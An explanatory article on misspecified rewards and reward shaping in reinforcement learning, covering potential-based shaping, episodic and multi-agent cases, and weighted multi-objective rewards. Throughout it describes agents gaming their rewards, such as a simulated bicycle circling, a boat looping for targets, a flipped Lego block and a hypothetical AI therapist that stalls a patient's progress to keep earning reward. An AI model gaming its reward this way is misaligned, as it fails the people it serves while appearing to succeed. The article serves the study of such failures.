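# Misspecified reward functions and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

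## What a shaping reward is and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only measure of success. People write the rule that produces this number, called the reward function, and they can get it wrong. A reward function is *misspecified* when it ranks behaviours differently from what its designers and the people affected want, in ways that matter. This often happens through *reward shaping*, which adds bonuses and penalties to a task's reward to speed up learning or bring in further goals. The additions can change which behaviour scores best, and the program then learns unintended behaviour. Examples come from robotics, video games, network defence, traffic control and the training of language models.

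The program that learns is the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which may be negative. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and training aims to make it large. Later rewards usually count for less, because a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The return is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 37 now. The states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such a task.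 "Markov" means that, apart from chance, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### Sparse rewards and the bonuses that supplement them

In many tasks the natural reward is *sparse*, meaning that the agent rarely receives it. In a board game, for example, the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the agent won or lost. An agent that starts out acting at random may never receive a sparse reward. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row, with three options each time, a random beginner succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and until it does, every policy it tries earns the same reward.

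Even when the signal arrives, it carries little information. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) illustrated this with an agent that her group at the Niels Bohr Institute had taught to balance a simulated bicycle. The agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It could twist the handlebars or shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. Suppose the agent turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back again, and the bicycle falls. The penalty is a single number, so the agent cannot tell from it which turn caused the fall or what it should have done instead.

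Randløv also pointed out that sparse rewards have an advantage. The trainer only has to know which outcomes are good and which are bad, not how to do the task, so the agent can find solutions that people have missed. Her example was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which handled one opening situation differently from the experts. Analysis showed that the program was right, though it had needed more than a million games to learn this.

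Most designers do not want to wait that long, so they add *dense* rewards, which arrive at many steps along the way. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe this as a frequent response to signals too sparse for ordinary algorithms to learn from, and count the complex video game Dota 2 among its successes. However, dense rewards put the designer's beliefs about how to do the task, including the mistaken ones, back into the reward.

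In symbols, the agent trains on

R′ = R + λF

Here R is the original reward, the one the task had before anyone added anything. F is the shaping reward, a bonus where it is positive and a penalty where it is negative. Both can depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The bonus weight λ is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much F counts against R. R′ is the shaped reward, and during training the agent has nothing else to go on. (Many papers write simply R + F and absorb the weight into F.)

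Because returns are sums, the shaped return of any policy is its original return plus λ times the return it collects from F. Take a policy A that does the task and a policy B that does not. B comes out ahead whenever

λ × (B's return from F − A's return from F) > A's original return − B's original return.

The formula doesn't limit how often an agent can collect the same bonus, so a policy can make up for any shortfall on the task by collecting enough bonuses.

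### The bicycle that rode in circles

Once the agent could balance, Randløv and Alstrøm wanted it to ride to a particular place. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), they note that this is harder than it may seem, since the agent has to stay upright and steer towards the goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

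On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to any goal outside the circle and then 40 metres further away, so a full lap makes no net progress. The reward function rewarded the approach but did not penalise the retreat, so the agent gained reward on every lap. Randløv and Alstrøm also gave the physical reason that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. A circling agent was therefore unlikely to fall, and it did well on both parts of the problem as the reward function scored them.

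Forbes and colleagues describe the bicycle riding small circles near the goal, but the original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, places the circles around the start. The agent didn't have to go near the goal to find the loophole.

Klassen also gives a numerical example. A bicycle stands on a line of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the line has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. From the far end, the direct ride has a return of −3 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move along the line towards the goal raises this to 106. But a step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1, so every back-and-forth adds 1 to the return, and the agent scores higher the longer it delays reaching the goal. In terms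 of the inequality above, a back-and-forth loses 2 in original reward and gains 3λ from the bonus, so it increases the return whenever λ is greater than two thirds.

Whether the bonus changes the best policy also depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99 and the full bonus, the direct ride is worth about 103 and endless shuttling between the first two positions about 51, so arriving is best again. With γ = 0.999, the direct ride is worth about 106 and shuttling about 501, so shuttling is best. Few people would think of the discount factor as part of the task.

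Other failures have much the same structure. Forbes and colleagues recall a soccer-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. They also discuss curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Many researchers add these bonuses without any particular task in mind. An agent with such a bonus can get stuck in front of a screen of flashing random images, because they never become predictable. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack one particular form, in which an agent that moves away from the goal loses the reward it earned by moving closer.

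The cover design of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, comes from the bicycle's trajectories.

### The intended objective, the original reward and the shaped reward

The *intended objective* is what the designers and the people affected want, and it does not appear in the formula for either R or R′. Designers first turn it into the original reward R, then turn R into the shaped reward R′. Either step can introduce a mismatch. Discussions of reward design often fail to distinguish the two steps, although they call for different checks.

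The bicycle example went wrong at the second step. If the original reward was for reaching the goal upright, it matched the intention well enough, and adding the bonus caused the problem. A mismatch can also occur at the first step, without any bonus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, illustrates this with an imagined household robot. The owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, so it could earn the reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

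*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot-arm task whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Instead of picking the block up and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly hard, the agent flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a fuller description of the outcome would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Conditions like these are easy to forget because people picturing a stack of blocks take them for granted.

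Scoring the trained agent on the original reward alone, without the bonuses, can detect a mismatch between the original and the shaped reward. A bicycle agent that circles forever would score poorly because it never reaches the goal. The test doesn't help with the Lego block, because flipping the block earns reward under the rule as written. Since the test uses the original reward as its standard, finding a mismatch between that reward and the intended objective takes evidence from outside the reward function, such as a person who looks at the table and sees no stack.

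Sometimes it is unclear which reward is the original one. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled to hit the same few targets repeatedly and did not finish the race. Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which describes the same agent, points to the idiosyncrasies of the game's reward function. The agent fails a test on the original reward if that reward is for finishing the race, as in the first description, but does very well if it is the game score, as in the second. Both descriptions are defensible, so anyone who reports a test on "the original reward" has to state what that reward was and why it is the right standard.

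### Bad rewards, bad behaviour and unfinished learning

Misspecification is a property of a reward function and exists before training starts, whereas *reward hacking* is behaviour that gains reward in a way that fails the intended objective. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking therefore depends on that objective. For example, *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes agents that learned to follow set paths, including full circles, so riding in a circle can be a success in that task.

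A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one may end up closer to what the designer wanted, even with the same faulty reward. A reward function that has caused no trouble with one learning algorithm may therefore fail with a better one.

An agent can also fail because it has not learned enough yet, which is not a hack. The longest of the first 151 rides in the balancing experiment covered 7 metres because the agent was still learning, not because the penalty for falling was wrong. On average, Randløv's agents needed about 500 falls before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduces a master list of hacking cases, makes the same distinction and restricts the term to behaviours that are "clearly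 hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

A faulty reward and an agent that hasn't learned the best policy can look alike, since in both cases the bicycle fails to reach the goal. One way to tell them apart is to score the intended behaviour, such as a manually controlled ride to the goal, on the shaped reward. If the agent's behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault, and further training will entrench the problem. If it scores lower, the agent has yet to find the best policy, and more training or wider exploration may help, though the reward could still have other faults. This comparison can miss another kind of failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that were trained on a correct reward and stay competent in new situations, but pursue the wrong goal.

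The categories also overlap. In Klassen's line of positions with γ = 0.99, riding to the goal is worth about 103 and shuttling about 51, so the intended policy is still optimal. The bonus can still keep the agent from finding that policy. An agent that has never reached the goal has no evidence of the reward of 100 there, and shuttling may be the best thing it has tried. If it keeps shuttling, it is hacking the reward, because it collects bonuses while failing the task, but it also has not learned enough.

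## Adding guidance without changing which behaviour is best

Klassen's bicycle gained reward by going back and forth because it kept the bonus for each step forward even after it stepped back. The obvious fix is to subtract the bonus when the bicycle steps back. If a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3, the bicycle loses 2 on each round trip, just as it would without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999, and most later work on safe shaping builds on it.

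### The theorem

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Usually this is a rough measure of how promising the state is, such as minus the distance to the goal, though any function of the state will do. Shaping is *potential-based* when the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward F is the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an F never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. They also proved that if F does not have this form, adding it makes a worse policy optimal in some environments.

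Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that bonuses that are not potential-based are not always harmful, but they have no guarantee that covers every environment. A designer who knows more about the task may have more freedom in choosing a bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

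Without such knowledge, even a small bonus is risky. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus the agent can collect only once can change which paths it prefers. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 is five steps away, γ is 0.99, and a landmark lies two steps off the route. Visiting the landmark delays the goal by four steps, which lowers the goal's discounted value by about 0.38. A single bonus of 0.4 for touching the landmark therefore makes the detour the best policy.

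### Why the shaping cancels out

The proof follows the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

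If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training seldom reaches the exact optimum. The theorem holds for any bonus weight λ, because λF is the shaping reward for the potential λΦ.

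In the earlier example, the goal is five steps away and gives a reward of 10, with γ = 0.99. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and no penalty for each step away. An agent that goes straight to the goal receives five bonuses, worth about 4.9 after discounting, and the goal reward, worth about 9.6. An agent that steps back and forth forever receives a bonus on every other step, worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.3. The last column of the table shows the results when potential-based shaping replaces this bonus, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal.

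| Policy | Original return | With +1 per step forward | With Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| To and fro for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |

The start has a potential of −5, so both policies gain exactly 5, and the original gap of 9.6 returns.

The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95, so one lap earns about 0.1. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward, and this lap is a counterexample. The 0.1 is part of the 5 that the agent would have received anyway, so the shaping still to come after the lap is worth 4.9 instead of 5. Even an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.05 per step, which adds up to 5 over an endless episode. Delay doesn't reduce the agent's total shaping reward, but it does postpone the 10 at the goal.

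### Episodes that end

The proof dropped the term γ^T Φ(s_T) by assuming that the episode never ends. Most training episodes do end, and the final state depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of how the term can then change which behaviour is best. An agent can move to either of two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), which is true of practically every discount factor in use.

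Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. This does not work, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. In 2017 he proposed setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, so that the shaping reward on the last step cancels the potential the agent has accumulated. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

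Grześ also applies this rule to time limits. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) instead keep the ordinary potential when time runs out and accept a small error. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, this error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### Changing potentials, advice about actions, and other complications

Designers often want to revise the potential during training, as they or the agent learn which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each shaping reward uses the potential of s when the agent left it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrived there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential during training, with guidance from a model that handles images and text. The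 order of the policies stays the same even if the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal.

Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that change over time. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program recomputes the arrival term of an old step with the current potential but keeps the old departure term, the two no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the same potential restores the right form, but the agent then trains on a series of slightly different problems. A subtler difficulty arises when the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience. The proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and Bahrpeyma argues that this does not guarantee that the best policies for the original task remain best.

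A potential that depends only on the state cannot encode advice about actions, such as "turn left here". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well. Shaping then subtracts the potential Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add it back when choosing an action.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential. Their program learned the potential alongside the policy, adjusting it until the shaping reward matched the advice. Because the potential started at zero, they believed that the agent had nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that the agent must instead add back the potential's current value, which soon stops being zero. Without that correction,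 once the potential has settled, the agent receives the advice as an ordinary bonus, with all the usual risks. The fault did not show in the 2015 experiments because they tested only good advice.

Behboudian and colleagues then added the correction and found that good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) instead, which lets the advice influence the agent's choices early on and gradually reduces that influence to zero.

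The sum of the shaping rewards telescopes along every path, even when the agent observes only part of the state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that choose their actions from a limited view. The designer can compute the potential from a full map that the agent never sees. For agents that track how likely each possible state is, Eck and colleagues defined potentials over those beliefs in 2016.

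When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy to preserve, so the usual aim is to preserve the set of *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping does this, and Lu and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is also necessary when each agent may have its own potential. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory to agents with several separate objectives.

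Nonzero potentials at the end of an episode can also change the equilibria of a game with several agents. Grześ considers a two-agent game that stops after two steps and pays 10, 9 or −10. The agents get −10 if they fail to coordinate, which is not an equilibrium because the first agent can secure the 9 by itself. A high enough potential on the −10 state could make it one, unless the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. Doing so guarantees only that the same equilibria exist, and shaping may still affect whether the agents settle on the 10 or the 9.

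### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem does not show how much potential-based shaping can help. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) answers part of this question by comparing two Q-learning agents. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

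Wiewiora compares two agents that learn tables of Q-values. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives only the original reward, but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values for each state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amount at every update. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's update. The second agent's update contains the same terms, because its Q-values for the next state include Φ(s′), which the update discounts by γ, and the Q-value it subtracts includes Φ(s). The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Agents that choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as nearly all do, will behave identically.

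At least for agents of this kind, potential-based shaping acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. The ideal guess is V*(s), the return of the best policy from s, though a designer who knew V* would have little need to train an agent. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

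In practice, people estimate the optimal value function, V*. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. As Klassen recounts, they estimated V* as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

A bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, the time to reach it even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment has no randomness. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which considers potentials supplied by a language model, gives no bound on how much a bad potential can slow learning.

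Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting an agent's initial Q-values covers agents that store those values in a table, but not agents that use a neural network. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence fails for potentials that change over time.

### How the choice of potential affects learning

Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. At −1, almost any result is better than the agent's estimate, so it repeats whichever action it tried first. At 1, every result is worse than the estimate, so the agent has to keep trying every action. Starting at 0 worked much better, and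 starting at 0.01 worked better still.

Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant c to every potential changes the shaping reward by (γ − 1)c on each step except the last and doesn't change which policy is best. They choose c to offset the starting values and the task's usual reward per step. In a second set of grid experiments, which gave a reward only for reaching the goal, only agents with c chosen this way found the best route within 250,000 steps. Shifting the potential also worked with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step, the most reliable agents had a shift that added 1 per step.

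The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode, where the potential must be zero, because the agent gets the whole constant back in one step. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, this became a large reward for ending the episode anywhere. Some agents got stuck returning to a spot where the time limit had once cut them off.

Müller and Kudenko also show that a smoothly varying potential always gives some steps a shaping reward with the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 50 is penalised for making progress unless the step raises the potential by more than about 0.5.

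Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most careful recent test, publishing their planned comparisons and statistical tests before starting the 160 training runs. Their neural-network agents crossed a small grid to reach a goal. In one task, a wall with a single gap blocked the way. In the other, a line of lava did, and stepping into it ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only the squares around them. The table gives the results for the lava task with a view of 7 by 7 squares and ten runs per row. "Average success" is the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over all of training.

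| Guidance | Average success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer, never paid back | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |

The ordinary bonus, the kind that sent the bicycle in circles, failed in all ten of these runs and in all ten on the wall task. Almost all of the agents trained with it went round in loops. Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path one helped. The straight-line one directs the agent towards the lava rather than the gap it needs to find. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no guidance was only just statistically significant here (p = 0.0499), but it was clearer when the agents saw 5 by 5 squares (p = 0.007).

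The deaths are a side effect of Grześ's remedy. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end, where they must be zero, so a step into any final state, including lava, earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. The theorem does not limit these extra deaths, which only waste time in a simulation but could do serious damage on a real machine.

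On the wall task with the smaller view, all ten agents without guidance learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never did. These failures remain unexplained. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small reward that negative potentials give for standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised instead, but two of ten agents still failed.

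### Curiosity bonuses

The original theorem does not cover exploration bonuses, which researchers call *intrinsic motivation*, because they usually depend on everything the agent has seen so far, not just on the two states in a step. Forbes and colleagues found a solution in 2024. If U_t is the discounted sum of all the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then the bonus at step t equals U_t − γU_{t+1}, which has the potential-based form with Φ = −U. The only remaining problem is at the end of the episode, because the total bonus still depends on what the agent did.

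*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step, so the agent can still learn from them before then. It works only if no bonus depends on later actions, which is true of most exploration bonuses. A more general version, *generalized reward matching*, subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay.

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in a small game where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each visit to a place earned a bonus that shrank with every return. Agents without a bonus never learned the task. At the largest bonus weight tested, agents with the plain bonus learned it but delayed finishing to collect more of the bonus, taking 62 steps on average. Taking the bonuses back at the end cut this to 51, and taking each one back ten steps later cut it to 38.

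The approach did not carry over to harder games. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents whose bonuses were deducted at the end of the episode never scored a point. Because later rewards count for less, the deduction has to grow with the delay to cancel the bonus. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus from the first step takes a final deduction about 23,000 times its size. Deducting bonuses after a shorter delay worked better, but still not as well as the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, then got worse as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

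An alternative called ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the returns from the original reward and from the bonus. It corrects the bonus only when the bonus would make an action look better than the current policy even though the original reward ranks it worse, or vice versa. The correction is just enough to prevent this. A version that phased in the correction beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038).

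The corrected bonuses need not be potential-based. This is consistent with the converse of the 1999 theorem, which concerns bonuses chosen without knowledge of the task. ADOPS uses estimates the agent has learned about the task, so its guarantee depends on how good those estimates are, and they are poor early in training. The guarantee also assumes that training will not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

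### The limit of the guarantee

In all of these results, the original reward defines which behaviour is best, whether or not it is the right reward. In the Lego task, where flipping the block earned the original reward, potential-based shaping might have helped the agent learn sooner, but it would not have changed how flipping ranked against other behaviours.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot add new goals to a task. A designer who penalises energy use or hard braking wants some policies to rank lower, but a shaping reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return cannot change their ranking. The penalty has to take another form, to which the theorem does not apply, so it may change the best policy more than the designer intended.

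## Weighing bonuses and penalties when goals conflict

A designer who adds a new goal to a task has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the old one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving taxi between an airport and a university that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Designers usually handle this with a *weighted sum*. They write a reward for each goal, multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. With two goals, this is the R + λF from the first section.

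The weight on a bonus or penalty sets how much of one goal the agent should give up for another. Suppose the taxi's original reward is −1 for every minute of the trip, and the designer adds a bonus of λ for each unit of energy it saves compared with normal driving. With λ = 1, saving a unit of energy makes up for one extra minute of the passenger's time. The designer may have picked 1 because it is a round number, without asking whether passengers would accept that trade. Some trade-offs are hard to quantify even after careful thought. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The same difficulty arises in network defence when confidentiality, integrity and availability have separate bonuses. Even with sensible weights, a reward can measure the wrong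 thing or leave something out.

### The weight at which the best policy changes

Suppose the taxi can drive in two ways. Policy A takes 10 minutes and saves 1 unit of energy, so its original return is −10 and its bonus return, before weighting, is 1. Policy B takes 14 minutes and saves 5 units. Without discounting, their shaped returns are −10 + λ and −14 + 5λ. B scores higher when 4λ is more than 4, so the best policy changes from A to B at λ = 1. Solving the inequality from the first section for λ gives the general formula:

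λ* = (loss in original return) / (gain in bonus return)

The best policy changes abruptly near λ = 1. At λ = 0.99, A scores −9.01 and B scores −9.05. At λ = 1.01, B scores higher, and the best trip takes 14 minutes instead of 10. Someone who had raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.9 would have seen no change in the best policy and might have concluded that the bonus was harmless.

Sometimes a designer can rule out the worst reversals in advance. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes language models that search for documents and then answer a question. The original reward is the answer's F1 score, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (fully correct), and the bonus, also from 0 to 1, measures retrieval progress. With a bonus weight of 0.25, a wrong answer scores at most 0.25 and a fully correct one at least 1, so the bonus can never put the wrong answer ahead. It can still reverse closer pairs. For example,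 an answer with an F1 of 0.4 and full retrieval credit scores 0.65, which beats an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no credit. Before training with the bonus, the researchers tested several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and counted such reversals among 2,617 pairs with unequal answer scores.

### Small rewards for intermediate steps

λ* is lower when a rival policy can collect more bonus. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a case where even a very small bonus does great damage. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. Designers often give shaping rewards for reaching instrumental goals.

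Marklund and colleagues score policies by their average reward per step in a model with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. On success, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

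With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends most of its time in the common state and averages a reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of λ for each step at the instrumental goal. Compared with moving on, staying there forever loses about 1.97 per step in true reward and gains about 0.99λ from the bonus, so λ* is about 2. Any larger bonus makes staying the best policy, even though the terminal goal is worth 100. The agent's average true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible in this model.

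The general result concerns rewards that conflate how good a state is in itself with how good its prospects are. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward that is (1 − β) parts true reward and β parts V*, the optimal value function, which here measures how much better or worse than average the future is from each state. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the mixture earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β slightly over 2% is enough.

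V* was also the ideal potential in the previous section. It is harmless as a potential because its value for a state is subtracted when the agent leaves that state, but if it is used as a reward, the agent receives it again for every step it stays.

An environment is vulnerable in this way when high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can visit, as often as it likes, states with good prospects but a reward well below average. Many real tasks seem to meet both conditions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues recall an agent from a 2018 study that was trained on a reward function learned from people and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a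 minute. Curing the patient would end these rewards, so the therapist might never progress to longer exercises.

This can happen even when nobody adds a bonus by hand. People choosing between two short clips of behaviour often pick the one likely to lead to more reward later, but the standard method of learning rewards from such choices treats them as judgements about the clips alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including unlimited data and one-step clips, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

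Their theorem on small mixtures covers only the three-state model, and they concede that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind. The ladder shows that the failure can occur in a larger task, but not how often it occurs or how small a bonus can cause it there.

### Policies that no weight selects

Suppose the taxi has a third option, policy C, which takes 12.5 minutes and saves 2.9 units of energy. A is faster but saves less, and B saves more but is slower, so neither beats C on both goals. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are Pareto optimal. Someone who finds B's 14 minutes too long and A's 1 unit too little might choose C, but an agent trained on the weighted sum will never choose it.

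| Policy | Original return, bonus return | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10, 1 | −9.5 | −9 | −8.5 |
| B | −14, 5 | −11.5 | −9 | −6.5 |
| C | −12.5, 2.9 | −11.05 | −9.6 | −8.15 |
| A or B by coin toss | −12, 3 | −10.5 | −9 | −7.5 |

No weight λ makes C beat both A and B, because C beats A only if λ is above 2.5/1.9 (about 1.32) and beats B only if λ is below 1.5/2.1 (about 0.71).

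The last row of the table shows the standard reply. A taxi that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between A and B takes 12 minutes and saves 3 units on average, which is better than C on both counts. If such mixtures are available, C is no longer Pareto optimal, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the geometry behind this. The average results of all policies, including random ones, fill a shape with flat sides and no dents, and each corner is the result of a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

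Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but not if they must be deterministic. They add that even with random policies, the weights may give poor control over which policy training produces. At λ = 1, for example, A, B and every mixture of the two score −9, so training could end with any of them.

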